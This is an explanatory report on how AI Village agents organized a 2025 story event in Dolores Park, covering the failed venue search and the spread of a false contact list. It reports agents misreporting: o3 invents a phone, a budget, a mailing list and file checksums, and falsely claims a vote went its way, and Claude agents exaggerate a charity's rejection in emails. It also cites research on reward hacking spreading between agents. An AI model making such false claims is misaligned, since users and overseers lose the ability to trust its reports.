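# How AI agents in the AI Village organized a public event in San Francisco

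## The AI Village and the agents that took part

On the evening of 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park, San Francisco, to hear a science-fiction story and vote on how it should continue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, AI agents had written the story, advertised the event and recruited the volunteer who read it aloud. The agents had aimed for 100 guests.

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own next steps. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The agents in this report belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025. In it, models from several companies work together on long-running, loosely worded goals. Each has its own computer, and anyone can follow their screens and conversation on a website.

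### Who runs the Village, and why

AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers and demonstrations of what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village. It is a project of Sage, a US charity, and had a staff of three when it wrote *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding appeal for the year from May 2025.

In *The AI Village*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution soon after the event, founder Adam Binksmith said he wants people to see what current systems can do and to get from that some sense of where things will stand in a year or two. His colleague Shoshannah Tekofsky gives a more specific reason for the project in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. Standard tests show whether a model can solve a coding problem or answer a factual question, but not what happens when it gets a computer, an internet connection and an instruction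 such as "raise money for charity".

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, who suggested it to Sage in August 2024. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he calls the project a "qualitative benchmark", announces a $100,000 gift to it, and admits he is biased towards his own idea.

Tekofsky describes the Village's results as existence proofs, meaning single cases that show something can happen but not how often or how reliably. The Village runs one copy of each model, and each copy accumulates its own notes, so an observer cannot tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's notes.

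### How an agent worked in spring 2025

A language model can only take in text and images and put out text, so everything an agent did on its computer went through a loop. The Village's server sent the model a prompt that included a screenshot. The model replied with an instruction from a fixed menu: move the mouse to these coordinates, click, type this text, scroll, or wait. The server carried out the instruction and sent back a new screenshot. Binksmith describes this loop in *How the AI Village works* (2026), and he described the same one to The Cognitive Revolution a year earlier. Before each choice, the agent also saw the earlier screenshots and its own reasoning from that session, along with its notes.

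The computers were rented Linux machines running a modified version of a demonstration released by Anthropic, Claude's developer. Agents could also type commands and get text back, which avoids the need to read a screen, but they seldom did. They were weak at reading screens, and models other than Claude missed buttons so often that the operators gave them an extra function that returned the coordinates of the item they needed to click.

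The agents did all this slowly. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, performed 3,496 computer actions in 64 hours, according to AI Digest's profile page *GPT-4.1*. That is less than one click or burst of typing per minute, though the model also posted 2,948 chat messages in that time.

Each agent had a Google Workspace account for dealing with the outside world. One agent's notes, which AI Digest reproduces in *o4-mini*, list Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides and Sheets. The agents could use their email addresses to open accounts elsewhere, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had set one up on Twitter. The operators did not give the agents their Google passwords, because the agents' screens were streamed live and would have shown any password they typed. An agent that was logged out therefore had to ask a human to log it back in, through a help-desk address in its prompt or through the chat.

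The agents coordinated in the chat, where members of the public could also write in spring 2025, until the operators closed it to them in mid-2025. Visitors gave advice, offered help, asked for unrelated favours and occasionally tried to talk the agents out of their instructions. This was part of the design, and at the launch Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether viewers would help or hinder the agents. Nothing in the chat distinguished the operators from everyone else, although the agents came to remember that Binksmith and his colleague Zak could fix things. At one point Claude Opus 4 kept a list in its notes of which people were helpful and which it should not trust.

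Those notes were the agents' memory. A model does not retain earlier sessions by itself, so after each chat message or computer session an agent could add a line of text to a file, which it saw before every later action. When the file grew too long, the same model condensed it. The operators imposed almost no structure on the notes, reasoning that a more capable model would keep better ones. They announced the goal only once, in a message at the start, and did not repeat it in the prompt, so the agents had to keep track of it themselves.

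GPT-4.1's last notes, dated 21 May, are an example of such a file. They begin by describing the event as a San Francisco science-fiction evening for about 100 people, run by human volunteers, "with no overt AI disclosure". They then list a colour palette, two compulsory hashtags, a rule against mentioning AI in public material, and which agent is in charge of what. The weakness of this method is that it can preserve hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces as if they were fact. Once a hallucination reached the file, it came back at every step until the agent happened to correct it.

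Some of this has since changed, so later descriptions of the Village do not all apply to the event. Binksmith writes that agents in 2026 are prompted to update their notes every 40 actions, that their prompt repeats the current goal, and that they need the operators' approval before contacting strangers. The operators added the approval rule after finding that agents often overestimated how valuable their messages were to recipients.

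### What the agents lacked

The agents could not speak or hear. AI Digest notes that they could in theory have connected speech software to an internet phone service, but that this would intimidate the average human too. They also had no phone, which was a problem because many websites send a code by text message before opening an account. Picture puzzles meant to keep out bots stopped most of the agents, and the Claude models tended to hesitate before ticking a box that declared them "not a robot".

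The agents had no budget at the start of the project, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro checked for available funds on the day of the event, it found none. The agents also had no bodies, so they needed someone in the park to read aloud, count votes and point a camera at the audience.

### Schedule and roster

The Village ran for two hours each weekday, starting at 11 a.m. San Francisco time. The agents were inactive outside those hours, so an email that arrived in the afternoon waited until the next session. On its public timeline, AI Digest dates the event project from 16 May to 18 June and lists 48 hours of running time, which matches 24 weekdays at two hours each. That is equivalent to a team of four working six eight-hour days.

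The Village numbers its days from 2 April 2025, so the project ran from day 45 to day 78. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the published log of the whole experiment, comes with a note that the count skips most weekends. That cannot be right for this period, because the timeline's day numbers match the calendar only if weekends are included. Binksmith's 2026 account gives the start date as 1 April, a day earlier than the timeline and the dataset.

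Four agents worked on the event at any one time. Three stayed throughout, and the operators replaced the fourth twice within two days to bring in newer models.

| Agent | Company | Joined the Village | Part in the event project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2 April 2025 | Throughout |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Throughout |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24 April 2025 | Throughout |
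| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | Until 22 May (day 51) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 22 May 2025 | 22 to 23 May |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 23 May 2025 | From 23 May (day 52) |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones are much more capable. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly dropped its assigned goals and invented resources such as a phone or a budget, and that GPT-5.2, which joined later in 2025, did neither. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 games in a chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8. In 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store, with only one avoidable human intervention (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). The Village has also grown. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 agents running eight hours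 a day in 2026.

### The agents' earlier experience

Before the event, the Village's only goal had been to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. (A second drive in 2026, without visitors in the chat, raised $510.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work in the first drive. It set up the first donation page, ran the Twitter account and sent out a press release. Of the agents that organized the event, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in the Village from the first day. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro joined partway through the drive, and Claude Opus 4 arrived after it was over.

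The drive had also shown how poorly the agents understood their own situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address because it had none to send it to. A human had to explain why the email would not go through. The agents had apparently believed they were all using the same computer until day 35, when they worked out that each had its own.

### How far to trust the records

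The fullest account of the event is the recap by AI Digest, which was raising between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the time and so stood to benefit from a charming success story. The recap calls the evening the "first ever AI-organised event", which Tekofsky later softened to "probably the first". Still, most of the recap describes failures at length and makes fun of the agents for them, and the operators are fairly open about when they stepped in. Binksmith's interview is less precise. He spoke from memory and said the project took "something like 60 hours", while the timeline gives 48 hours.

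AI Digest's website also carries a day-by-day narrative, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and AI Digest rightly labels it as possibly inaccurate. It puts o4-mini's arrival on day 48, but the timeline and o4-mini's own notes both put it on 22 May, which is day 51. A quoted message from Binksmith, in which he tells o4-mini that it joined "today", also carries the wrong day number. According to AI Digest, the model that produced such summaries had no access to the agents' computer sessions, so it relied largely on what the agents reported in the chat. The narrative is useful for following the order of events but unreliable for individual details.

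Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story, is the best witness to the evening. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she quotes her emails with the agents, most of them with times, and she had no part in running the Village. She was still a sympathetic participant. She works with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and she hoped to set a precedent for people treating AI kindly. She first heard of the event on 17 June, so she has no first-hand knowledge of the month before it.

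Her account also helps check the others. Schiavo and the recap both report three pizzas, while the Claude narrative reports two. Her account and the narrative also differ on which branch the audience chose at the second vote. She puts attendance at "20-odd people" in one place and "25 or so" in another, while the narrative gives about 25 and AI Digest gives 23. Nobody has published a list of names, but the estimates are close enough that the difference matters little.

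All of these draw on the Village's log. Anyone can replay the Village on its website, and researchers can apply for the full dataset, which covers more than a year and holds about 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million steps of computer use, with screenshots. The operators removed passwords and some personal information and held back the exact prompts. The log is strong evidence of what an agent wrote or clicked, and when, but an agent's statements may be false. AI Digest warns users to treat what agents report as claims and check them against the screenshots.

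The Village has received little outside scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues count it among a new class of tests that set agents long, messy tasks in the real world, and they complain that the write-ups often come only from the people who ran the experiment. They add that when humans may step in, it is hard to tell which achievements are the agent's. Tekofsky, a member of the Village's staff, is one of the paper's co-authors.

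## May to June 2025: choosing the goal and failing to book a venue

### How the agents arrived at the goal

The charity drive ended on 9 May 2025, and the agents spent the next two days planning a "One-Million-Reach" project. AI Digest's timeline records only some branding ideas for it. On 12 May the agents began a holiday, when Village agents do as they like until the next goal starts. o3 organized a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, which lasted about twelve minutes, and then proposed that the agents take turns adding a sentence to a story. They continued the story into the following day and wrote more than 160 sentences. These details come from AI Digest's *Holiday*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning about inaccuracies.

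The agents were on sentence 154 when Binksmith checked in on 13 May. He asked them to discuss their next goal and passed on some suggestions from viewers: build a website about AI safety, play Pokémon, write interactive fiction, or organize a physical event for 100 people, which was his own favourite.

AI Digest's recap gives a slightly different account. The agents were keen to write an interactive story together, and the operators gently pointed out that this was a slightly underwhelming project for a team of frontier models. The agents then offered to combine the story with the 100-person event, which someone had suggested on Twitter. The two accounts are compatible. In both, a person suggested the event and its target of 100 guests, which the agents later missed by a wide margin, and the agents proposed combining the event with the story. The story was also mostly their idea, since they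 had already been writing fiction for two days when they received the list of suggestions.

They settled on the goal on 14 May. The next day, Binksmith posted the wording, "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person", and asked whether they wanted any changes. The wording did not specify a date, place or budget.

### The search for a room

The agents split up the work quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outlined the story, GPT-4.1 wrote it out in the chat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures. o3 took responsibility for the venue. A week later, GPT-4.1's notes, which AI Digest reproduces, still listed o3 as the owner of "venue/logistics".

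o3 started on 15 May with Peerspace, a website where people rent out rooms and halls for events. It found three places priced from $460 to $920 and noted that the San Francisco Public Library had free rooms. When someone asked how the agents would pay, o3 mentioned "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith told it that there was no such card and that he thought it was a hallucination. The agents switched to a plan of crowdfunding and ticket sales, and the session ended without a decision on any of the rooms.

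Selling tickets was a plausible idea, since the cheapest room would have cost $4.60 a head for 100 guests. But the agents had no account for collecting the money or paying the owner. In a comment under *My pitch for the AI Village*, a member of the Village team explained that giving the agents bank accounts was difficult because they would probably leak the details through the livestream or their notes. The worry was reasonable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before.

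The agents still acted as if they had a budget after Binksmith corrected them. AI Digest mentions visitors who reminded them that they had no money, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet later began negotiating by email with a venue that turned out to cost $7,500. This was presumably The Melody SF, which quoted $7,500 to $15,500 according to the day-by-day narrative. Even the lower figure was almost four times what the agents had raised for charity in their previous project.

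Free and public venues had other conditions. On 16 May o3 searched the city parks department's websites and found the County Fair Building, a 280-seat public hall that required an application 30 days ahead. The narrative also lists the San Francisco Public Library, the Mission Recreation Center, the Ohana Floor in Salesforce Tower, and InCommon, a LinkedIn space. These places required a permit, proof of US charity status or more notice than the agents could give, though AI Digest does not say which requirement applied to which place. Claude Opus 4 proposed the public library in Oakland, across the bay, which had a suitable free room. However, the room closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays, and the agents had planned their event for 7 p.m.

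At least one venue turned the agents down. In a comment on *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone from Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue with close ties to the AI safety community, wrote that it had declined the agents' request. The commenter said that an AI Village event there would have felt "more fake" than one at a mainstream venue, and that it wasn't a good deal for Lighthaven anyway. The reply from the Village side implies that a visitor had suggested Lighthaven to the agents.

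Several of these obstacles were less firm than the agents thought. The goal had no deadline, so they could have applied for the County Fair Building on 16 May and held the event on any free date from the middle of June, if they could have met the hall's other terms. They could have moved the event to a Saturday afternoon to suit the Oakland library. Saturday evening was an odd choice anyway, because it fell outside the agents' running hours and the operators would have had to switch them on specially. AI Digest is part of Sage, which has charity status. None of the published accounts mentions the agents asking about applying in Sage's name, though a venue might well have refused such an application for an event planned by software.

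### Eight emails

By AI Digest's count, o3 sent one email to a venue in 26 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four. The accounts list seven venues that the agents contacted, including Lighthaven, The Melody SF and the Oakland library, so the eight emails could have been one to each venue and one follow-up. Some of the "contact" may have been only reading a web page or filling in a form.

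Four agents working two hours each weekday put in a total of about 150 hours over that period, or roughly 19 hours per email. They failed for lack of effort. They had working email accounts from the start, and writing to a venue is among the easiest tasks for a language model.

They were also capable of sending far more. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in autumn 2025 when four Claude agents, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements, and the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. Still, the attempt rules out the idea that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped at three because it could not send more.

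The agents spent much of their time on documents. On 14 May Binksmith told them that whenever he checked on them, at least three of the four were normally writing Google Docs, and were usually stuck trying to share or open them. He asked them to use the chat and their notes instead. The profile page AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, also written by a model, praises that agent's "admirable persistence" in coordinating the venue research, citing its comparison documents and its follow-ups with several venues. But the research resulted in only three emails. GPT-4.1 spent its last recorded computer sessions, from 19 to 21 May, on an invitation tweet, a story outline, Instagram and an accessibility checklist.

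The agents also lost hours to repetition. In late May, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced more than 40 times in a row, in slightly different words, that it would stop using the computer, until Binksmith stepped in. Kapoor and colleagues list "unproductive loops", persistent hallucination and trouble with graphical interfaces among the main limitations of the Village's agents, and all three were common during the venue search.

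### The phone call

The Oakland library did not answer the emails. As the planned date approached, Claude Opus 4 concluded that someone would have to phone the library, which none of the agents could do.

Claude Opus 4 recognized that it could not make the call. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the operators and asked them to make it. o3 insisted that it was handling the matter and presented itself as the team's caller. AI Digest treats these reactions as the project's clearest example of how much the agents differed in situational awareness, meaning an agent's grasp of what it is and can do.

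Ten minutes after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email, a visitor in the chat offered to phone the library. While the visitor and the agents were working out what to say, the visitor pointed out that the library took bookings online, so nobody needed to call. The agents tried to book through the website but never got a room. The closing time may have been why, though AI Digest does not give a reason.

o3's claim to have a phone was a false belief, or at least a false statement, and the Village team has two guesses about where such claims came from. The first is that o3 fills gaps with invented details and then forgets that it invented them. When the team gave agents empty notes and told them to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. That does little harm while the notes still identify the details as made up. But if the label drops out when the agent condenses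 its notes, the invention comes back later looking like a fact. The team checked how often each model did this, and found that o3 did it a lot and that the others did not share the habit.

The second guess concerns o3's tendency to put itself in charge. Visitors once pressed the agents to vote on whether o3 should keep leading them. Without checking the result, o3 reported that a public vote had gone its way, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Being the only agent with a phone would similarly have made o3 indispensable. But the AI Village team says it has not caught o3 expressing an intention to lie. The first guess seems enough to explain the phone, and it also explains the credit card.

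o3 continued to claim it had a phone until the end of the project. Schiavo, who read the story in the park, asked the agents for a call on 17 June, partly to see what would happen if she pressed them. She writes that o3 kept insisting it could call her, and at one point said it had a cell phone and was named Olivia Zhao.

The other agents did little to contain this. AI Digest says they tended to take o3's statements at face value and copy them into their own notes. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* similarly reports that the model agreed to 97% of the 40 counted requests it received from other agents over its whole time in the Village. The Claude models could also be confused about phones. An undated post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's profile page describes it pressing "call" and expecting it to work, with no audio in either direction, though this may have happened on another occasion.

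### Why the sign-ups failed

Online booking might have been enough for the Oakland library, but the agents still wanted to be able to phone other venues that did not reply, and they could not count on a second volunteer. So they tried to open accounts with every relevant service they could think of, including Zoom for video calls, TextNow and Google Voice for internet phone numbers, and Twilio, which lets programs make calls and send messages.

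Even a successful sign-up would not have let the agents make a call, because they had not set up the speech software that a call also needed. So they had misunderstood what they lacked when they made the plan, before any sign-up failed.

The agents opened accounts on some sites, including Twitter, the design tool Canva and the shared text editor Etherpad. Other services blocked them by requiring personal identification or a code sent by text message. o3 could not get its invitation on Partiful, a website for party invitations, past the text-message check.

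AI Digest links the agents' failures at picture puzzles to their generally poor understanding of images, which was also evident in the artwork they produced for the event. A better model could overcome this weakness without any new equipment, but it could not make up for a missing phone number.

The Claude models hesitated to tick the "not a robot" box, but calling this incompetence would be unfair because the declaration would have been false. Claude Opus 4 expressed a broader reluctance in its notes from September 2025, writing that it "cannot create social media accounts" because of an "internal restriction". This self-description may not be accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by the same company, had opened a Twitter account without this trouble. But whether or not the restriction was real, the note gave Claude Opus 4 a continuing reason not to try.

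The checks mostly worked, but the agents were slow to draw conclusions from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to get into TextNow after the venue search had ended, when there was no longer anyone to call.

### The operators end the search

AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone much better with one of the Claude models in charge. That is probably true, since o3 was responsible for the venue but sent only one of the eight emails to venues, and it told the other agents about a budget and a phone that did not exist. However, the two Claude models sent the other seven emails and did not get a room either. Without o3, they would still have had no money and no way to speak to venues by phone.

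In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo gives a broader explanation, that most of the agents' plans failed because they did not realize the limits of their own abilities. This fits the problems with the phone and the credit card well, but it does not explain why agents with working email wrote to so few places. Finding a free room for 100 people is hard for anyone, and a human organizer would expect to send dozens of enquiries. The low number of emails was the cause the agents could most easily have fixed themselves.

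Binksmith eventually told the agents to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park, not bother with a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. His instruction means that this project does not fit the label "setup-only", which Kapoor and colleagues give to the human role in the Village.

The sources appear to give different dates for the instruction. AI Digest's recap puts it on "day 20", and its narrative puts it on Village day 70, which is 10 June. These are probably the same day, because 10 June was the 20th weekday counting from 14 May, when the agents chose the goal. It was also 26 days after Binksmith's message of 15 May, which would also explain the 26 days in the email count. If "day 20" meant calendar days, the instruction would have come in the first days of June. The time-stamped chat log would show which date is right.

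Telling the agents to skip the permit probably saved the event. Later in June, they did try to get a permit, for a second gathering in the same park on the 29th. According to AI Digest's *Holiday* summary for that week, they got stuck at the booking system's login page without the password and received no reply from the operators' help address for more than 24 hours. A similar delay in the second week of June would have used up much of the time left before the first event.

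o3 responded to Binksmith's instruction immediately by choosing Dolores Park, a large public park in San Francisco's Mission District. The agents set the event for Wednesday 18 June, which gave them eight days to find an audience.

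## June 2025: the contact list that never existed

With the park settled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and started tweeting about the event. Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni slack" (a private group chat), neither of which existed. AI Digest writes that o3 invented the list "for no apparent reason". No published account explains the number, although 93 guests would have come close to the agents' target of 100.

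### How the other agents came to believe in it

o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after *Resonance*, the title of the agents' story. This was probably the most damaging step. Until then the list was only a remark in the chat. Now there was a file with a matching name, and the word "export" implied that the names had come from somewhere. An agent that opened it would see no names, which is also what it would see if the names had gone missing.

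The agents then wrote in their notes that the list existed, so each of them read the claim dozens of times per session without the conversation it came from. Kozobarich points out that condensing notes tends to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them. A note that o3 had mentioned a list could easily turn into a note that the team had one.

Once all four agents had the list in their notes, any of them could ask another and get confirmation, but it was worthless because all four memories traced back to o3. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", a tendency to go along with what others say. AI Digest's profile page *o3* partly supports this. Over o3's whole time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests from it that AI Digest counted, and followed through on 71%. These were requests rather than factual claims, but o3's message about the list was also a request,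 and agreeing to look for a list means accepting that it exists.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this kind of failure a "false consensus". By its definition, a group reaches false consensus when its agents' use of an error as a premise for something else stays above a set level for several rounds. Merely repeating the error does not count. The Village agents seem to qualify, since all four organized their work around the list for days.

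*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which other agents all argued for the same wrong answer. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also involved in this episode. Of the questions it had answered correctly alone, it got 40% wrong straight after the discussion, and 34% wrong when it had only a summary of the discussion, as a Village agent would the next day. For GPT-5 the figures were 27% and 3%, so a false belief does not always survive in notes. The other agents in these tests had instructions to persuade, which nobody in the Village had.

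### Four days of searching

According to AI Digest, all four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. They searched Google Drive for hours, and o3 reported SHA-256 checksums for files that were not there, according to AI Digest's day-by-day narrative. A SHA-256 checksum is a long code calculated from a file's exact contents and used to check that two copies are identical. Nobody can calculate one for a missing file, so o3 must have either made the codes up or calculated them from something else, such as the empty file. To the other agents, the codes would have looked like proof that o3 had the file. o3 later used such codes in real software work, and it may have included them here because technical reports often do.

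Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from addresses in its own mailbox, but ended up with only the agents themselves and the operators' help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and added three contacts at venues, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets. The media outlets might have been worth writing to, but the new lists were otherwise useless for finding guests. If anything, a partly filled file supported the false belief more than an empty one would have.

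The sources disagree about when this happened. AI Digest's recap places it after the choice of Dolores Park on 10 June (day 70), while the narrative puts it under day 63 (3 June). The recap's order is more convincing. Four weekday sessions starting on 10 June would end on 13 June, the day Binksmith told the agents that they were remembering something false. The narrative prints his message under day 63, though it is dated day 73, and has at least one other date wrong. But o3 may have first mentioned the list in early June, and the long search may have come a week later.

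Tekofsky says the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, so she is presumably counting all the running time in that period, a sixth of the project's total. That may be slightly too high for the search alone, because the narrative describes the agents struggling with their sign-up form on 11 June. But if the recap's order is right, the search affected four of the last seven sessions before the event.

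### Why the visitors' corrections failed

The agents kept searching even though several visitors repeatedly told them the file had never existed. AI Digest doesn't explain why, but the way the Village worked suggests some possible reasons. The corrections arrived in the same chat as plenty of nonsense from visitors, including a "Liberation protocol" and requests for emails about budgies. For a correction to last, all four agents also had to record it in their separate notes. If one did not, that agent would bring up the list again.

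Failing to find the file proved little either, because the agents regularly lost track of real documents. When o4-mini tried to share the draft of the story in May, nobody could find it in Google Drive, and it turned out to be scattered in fragments across several documents. It was reasonable to guess that the list was lost too. o3 was also inclined to explain problems this way. In a later exercise, it described its weakness as blaming "external bugs", such as Drive glitches, before questioning its own approach, and said its teammates should respond by checking whether they could reproduce the problem. That would not have helped here, since none of them could find the file and all of them remembered it.

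Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which the agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and took the humans' correction as gaslighting. Claude Opus 4.5 later called the incident a "formative moment" in a history of the Village. Kozobarich does not date the incident or identify the document, so it may be unrelated to the contact list. Her explanation, which fits both cases, is that the agents had extensive records of searching for the document and discussing it. This made its existence seem well established, although the records were evidence only of the search.

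On 13 June, Binksmith wrote to the agents himself. He said he had heard that they thought their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost, and that this was "categorically" incorrect. He explained that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". Strictly speaking, this was about form responses and not the mailing list. The two were probably versions of the same story, since a list of 93 contacts would have had to come from somewhere, and the narrative treats them as one. (The form did have real responses by 16 June, when Claude Opus 4 checked it and found eight.)

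According to the recap, the agents gave up after four days and recognized that the list had never existed. It does not attribute this to Binksmith's message, but the timing suggests that the message helped. The agents remembered him as someone who could fix things. He also explained why they remembered something that had not happened, so they did not have to choose between his word and their notes.

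*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Six agents exchanged messages, kept private notes, and searched a small simulated web to which they could add articles. One agent had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge it. When simply asked about such claims, none of the ten models tested accepted more than about 9% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, average acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. In tests on two small models, silencing the promoter halfway through made almost no difference, because the notes and articles remained.

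Yu and colleagues also tried several remedies. A general reminder to think independently lowered acceptance only from 84% to 80%, while a specific correction sent to every agent lowered it to 28%. This is good evidence that specific corrections work better than general warnings, but it does not explain why Binksmith succeeded where the visitors failed, because the visitors' corrections were also specific and visible to all the agents in the chat.

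*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that bad habits can also spread between agents, using agents that could cheat on programming tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, 34% of them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents deterred cheating much more than these rejections did. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Written notes passed on little of the effect. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record and 39% of new agents that had only the first agent's notes. In the Village, notes were enough to keep the false belief going, perhaps because the claim that a list exists fits into one line of text, while a way of cheating is harder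 to pass on.

### The pictures that nobody used

During the same project, the agents forgot work they could have used. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story with DeepAI, an online image generator, and AI Digest thought it far better than what ended up in the slides. Gemini first tried to share its pictures by pasting them into the chat as base64, which encodes an image file as a long string of text, but the chat cut the string off. Gemini then emailed one picture to all the other agents, who ignored it. It did not send the rest and apparently forgot about them. The operators found the artwork on its computer after the event.

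AI Digest says it is still exploring why some information stays in the agents' shared memory and some does not. One likely reason is that the notes could only hold text. Any agent could copy down the claim about the list, but a picture stayed in memory only if someone recorded where it was and what it was for. The list also included a task for another agent, whereas Gemini's email seems not to have prompted anyone to act. But the text-only format cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made an audience poll on Mentimeter and never shared it, though sharing a poll only requires a link, which the notes could hold.

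### Was o3 the problem?

Tekofsky later attributed such inventions to o3's habit of filling gaps with placeholder data and then forgetting that the data was fake. In one example from AI Village, agents with empty notes had to make a personal website, and o3 made up a person called Alex Doe to put on it. The explanation fits the contact list well, although nobody has published the note in which o3 began treating placeholder data as real.

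It also does not require o3 to have lied. Tekofsky's team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. She still describes o3's placeholders as false claims made without expressed intent to deceive.

o3 was clearly the worst offender. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* teased it in September 2025 about "cell 47 of the 93-person contact list you made up", and added that it had since invented merchandise sales as well. The operators removed it at the end of November, after months of this. But o3 could not have cost the other agents four days if they had checked what it told them. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that one hallucinating agent could "poison the well" for the rest, and that the group could get dragged down by its weakest member. If he wanted to get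 things done, he said, he would use four copies of Claude Opus 4.

That might have avoided this particular list, but Claude models had the same problem in autumn 2025. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people were eligible for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and the Claude agents repeated this in dozens of emails, exaggerating it more over time. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly. Its notes contained both the rejection and Claude Sonnet 4.5's version, but it went on to write that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

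A single agent would have had no colleagues to mislead it. Tekofsky reports that in a few experiments where one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. This is weak evidence, because she gives no figures and does not name the goals. If it holds, though, the extra agents' work mostly just offset the problems they caused each other, while four agents used roughly four times as much computing as one.

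Groups of agents can do better than this. When the agents later competed at computer games, they announced which games they were winning, and those who copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. In repeat runs without a shared chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that hallucinations became less common as agents worked one after another, although factual accuracy and answer quality also fell. As far as the published accounts show, no agent in the Village had the job of checking what the others said.

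## June 2025: finding guests and a host, and the evening in Dolores Park

The agents had eight days to find an audience, and their best means of reaching people was the Twitter account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had opened for the charity drive. By the time of AI Digest's recap, the account had more than 400 followers and over 100 posts. To get 100 guests from it, about one follower in four would have had to come to Dolores Park on a Wednesday evening, and the followers were unlikely to all live in San Francisco.

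Some of the publicity also came too early. AI Digest reproduces a grand promotional tweet that the agents wrote before they had a venue, a website or a sign-up form. When a visitor suggested a mascot, Claude Opus 4 began designing one called Kibo-chan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made its own version with an image generator, but the agents used neither.

In May, GPT-4.1 had written in its notes that public material should not mention AI. By mid-June the agents had dropped this rule or forgotten it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was writing to strangers as part of "the AI team". The change probably helped a great deal, because most of the people who eventually came were interested in AI and would have had little reason to attend a reading of an unknown science-fiction story by authors who did not say they were AIs.

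### The sign-up form

According to AI Digest's day-by-day narrative, the agents made several sign-up forms on 11 June, none of which the public could open. o3 kept sharing web addresses with the end missing, which led to an error page. After dozens of attempts, visitors in the chat taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory.

This mistake follows from the way the agents used their computers. The address of a Google form contains a long string of random letters and digits, and one wrong or missing character breaks it. Copying the address takes several actions, each with its own screenshot, while typing it takes one. Typing therefore looks quicker to an agent, and the error stays hidden until somebody clicks the link.

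The agents also could not easily tell when a form was broken, because a form can open normally for the account that created it and still be inaccessible to everyone else. According to AI Digest's recap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed the form after a person told it that the form did not work. Without such reports, the agents could easily have kept advertising a form that nobody could fill in.

The agents had similar problems later. On the night of the event, o3 spent about an hour trying to paste a link into the chat. In August, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents lost two full days to another Google form that only o3 could open, until a human found the right address.

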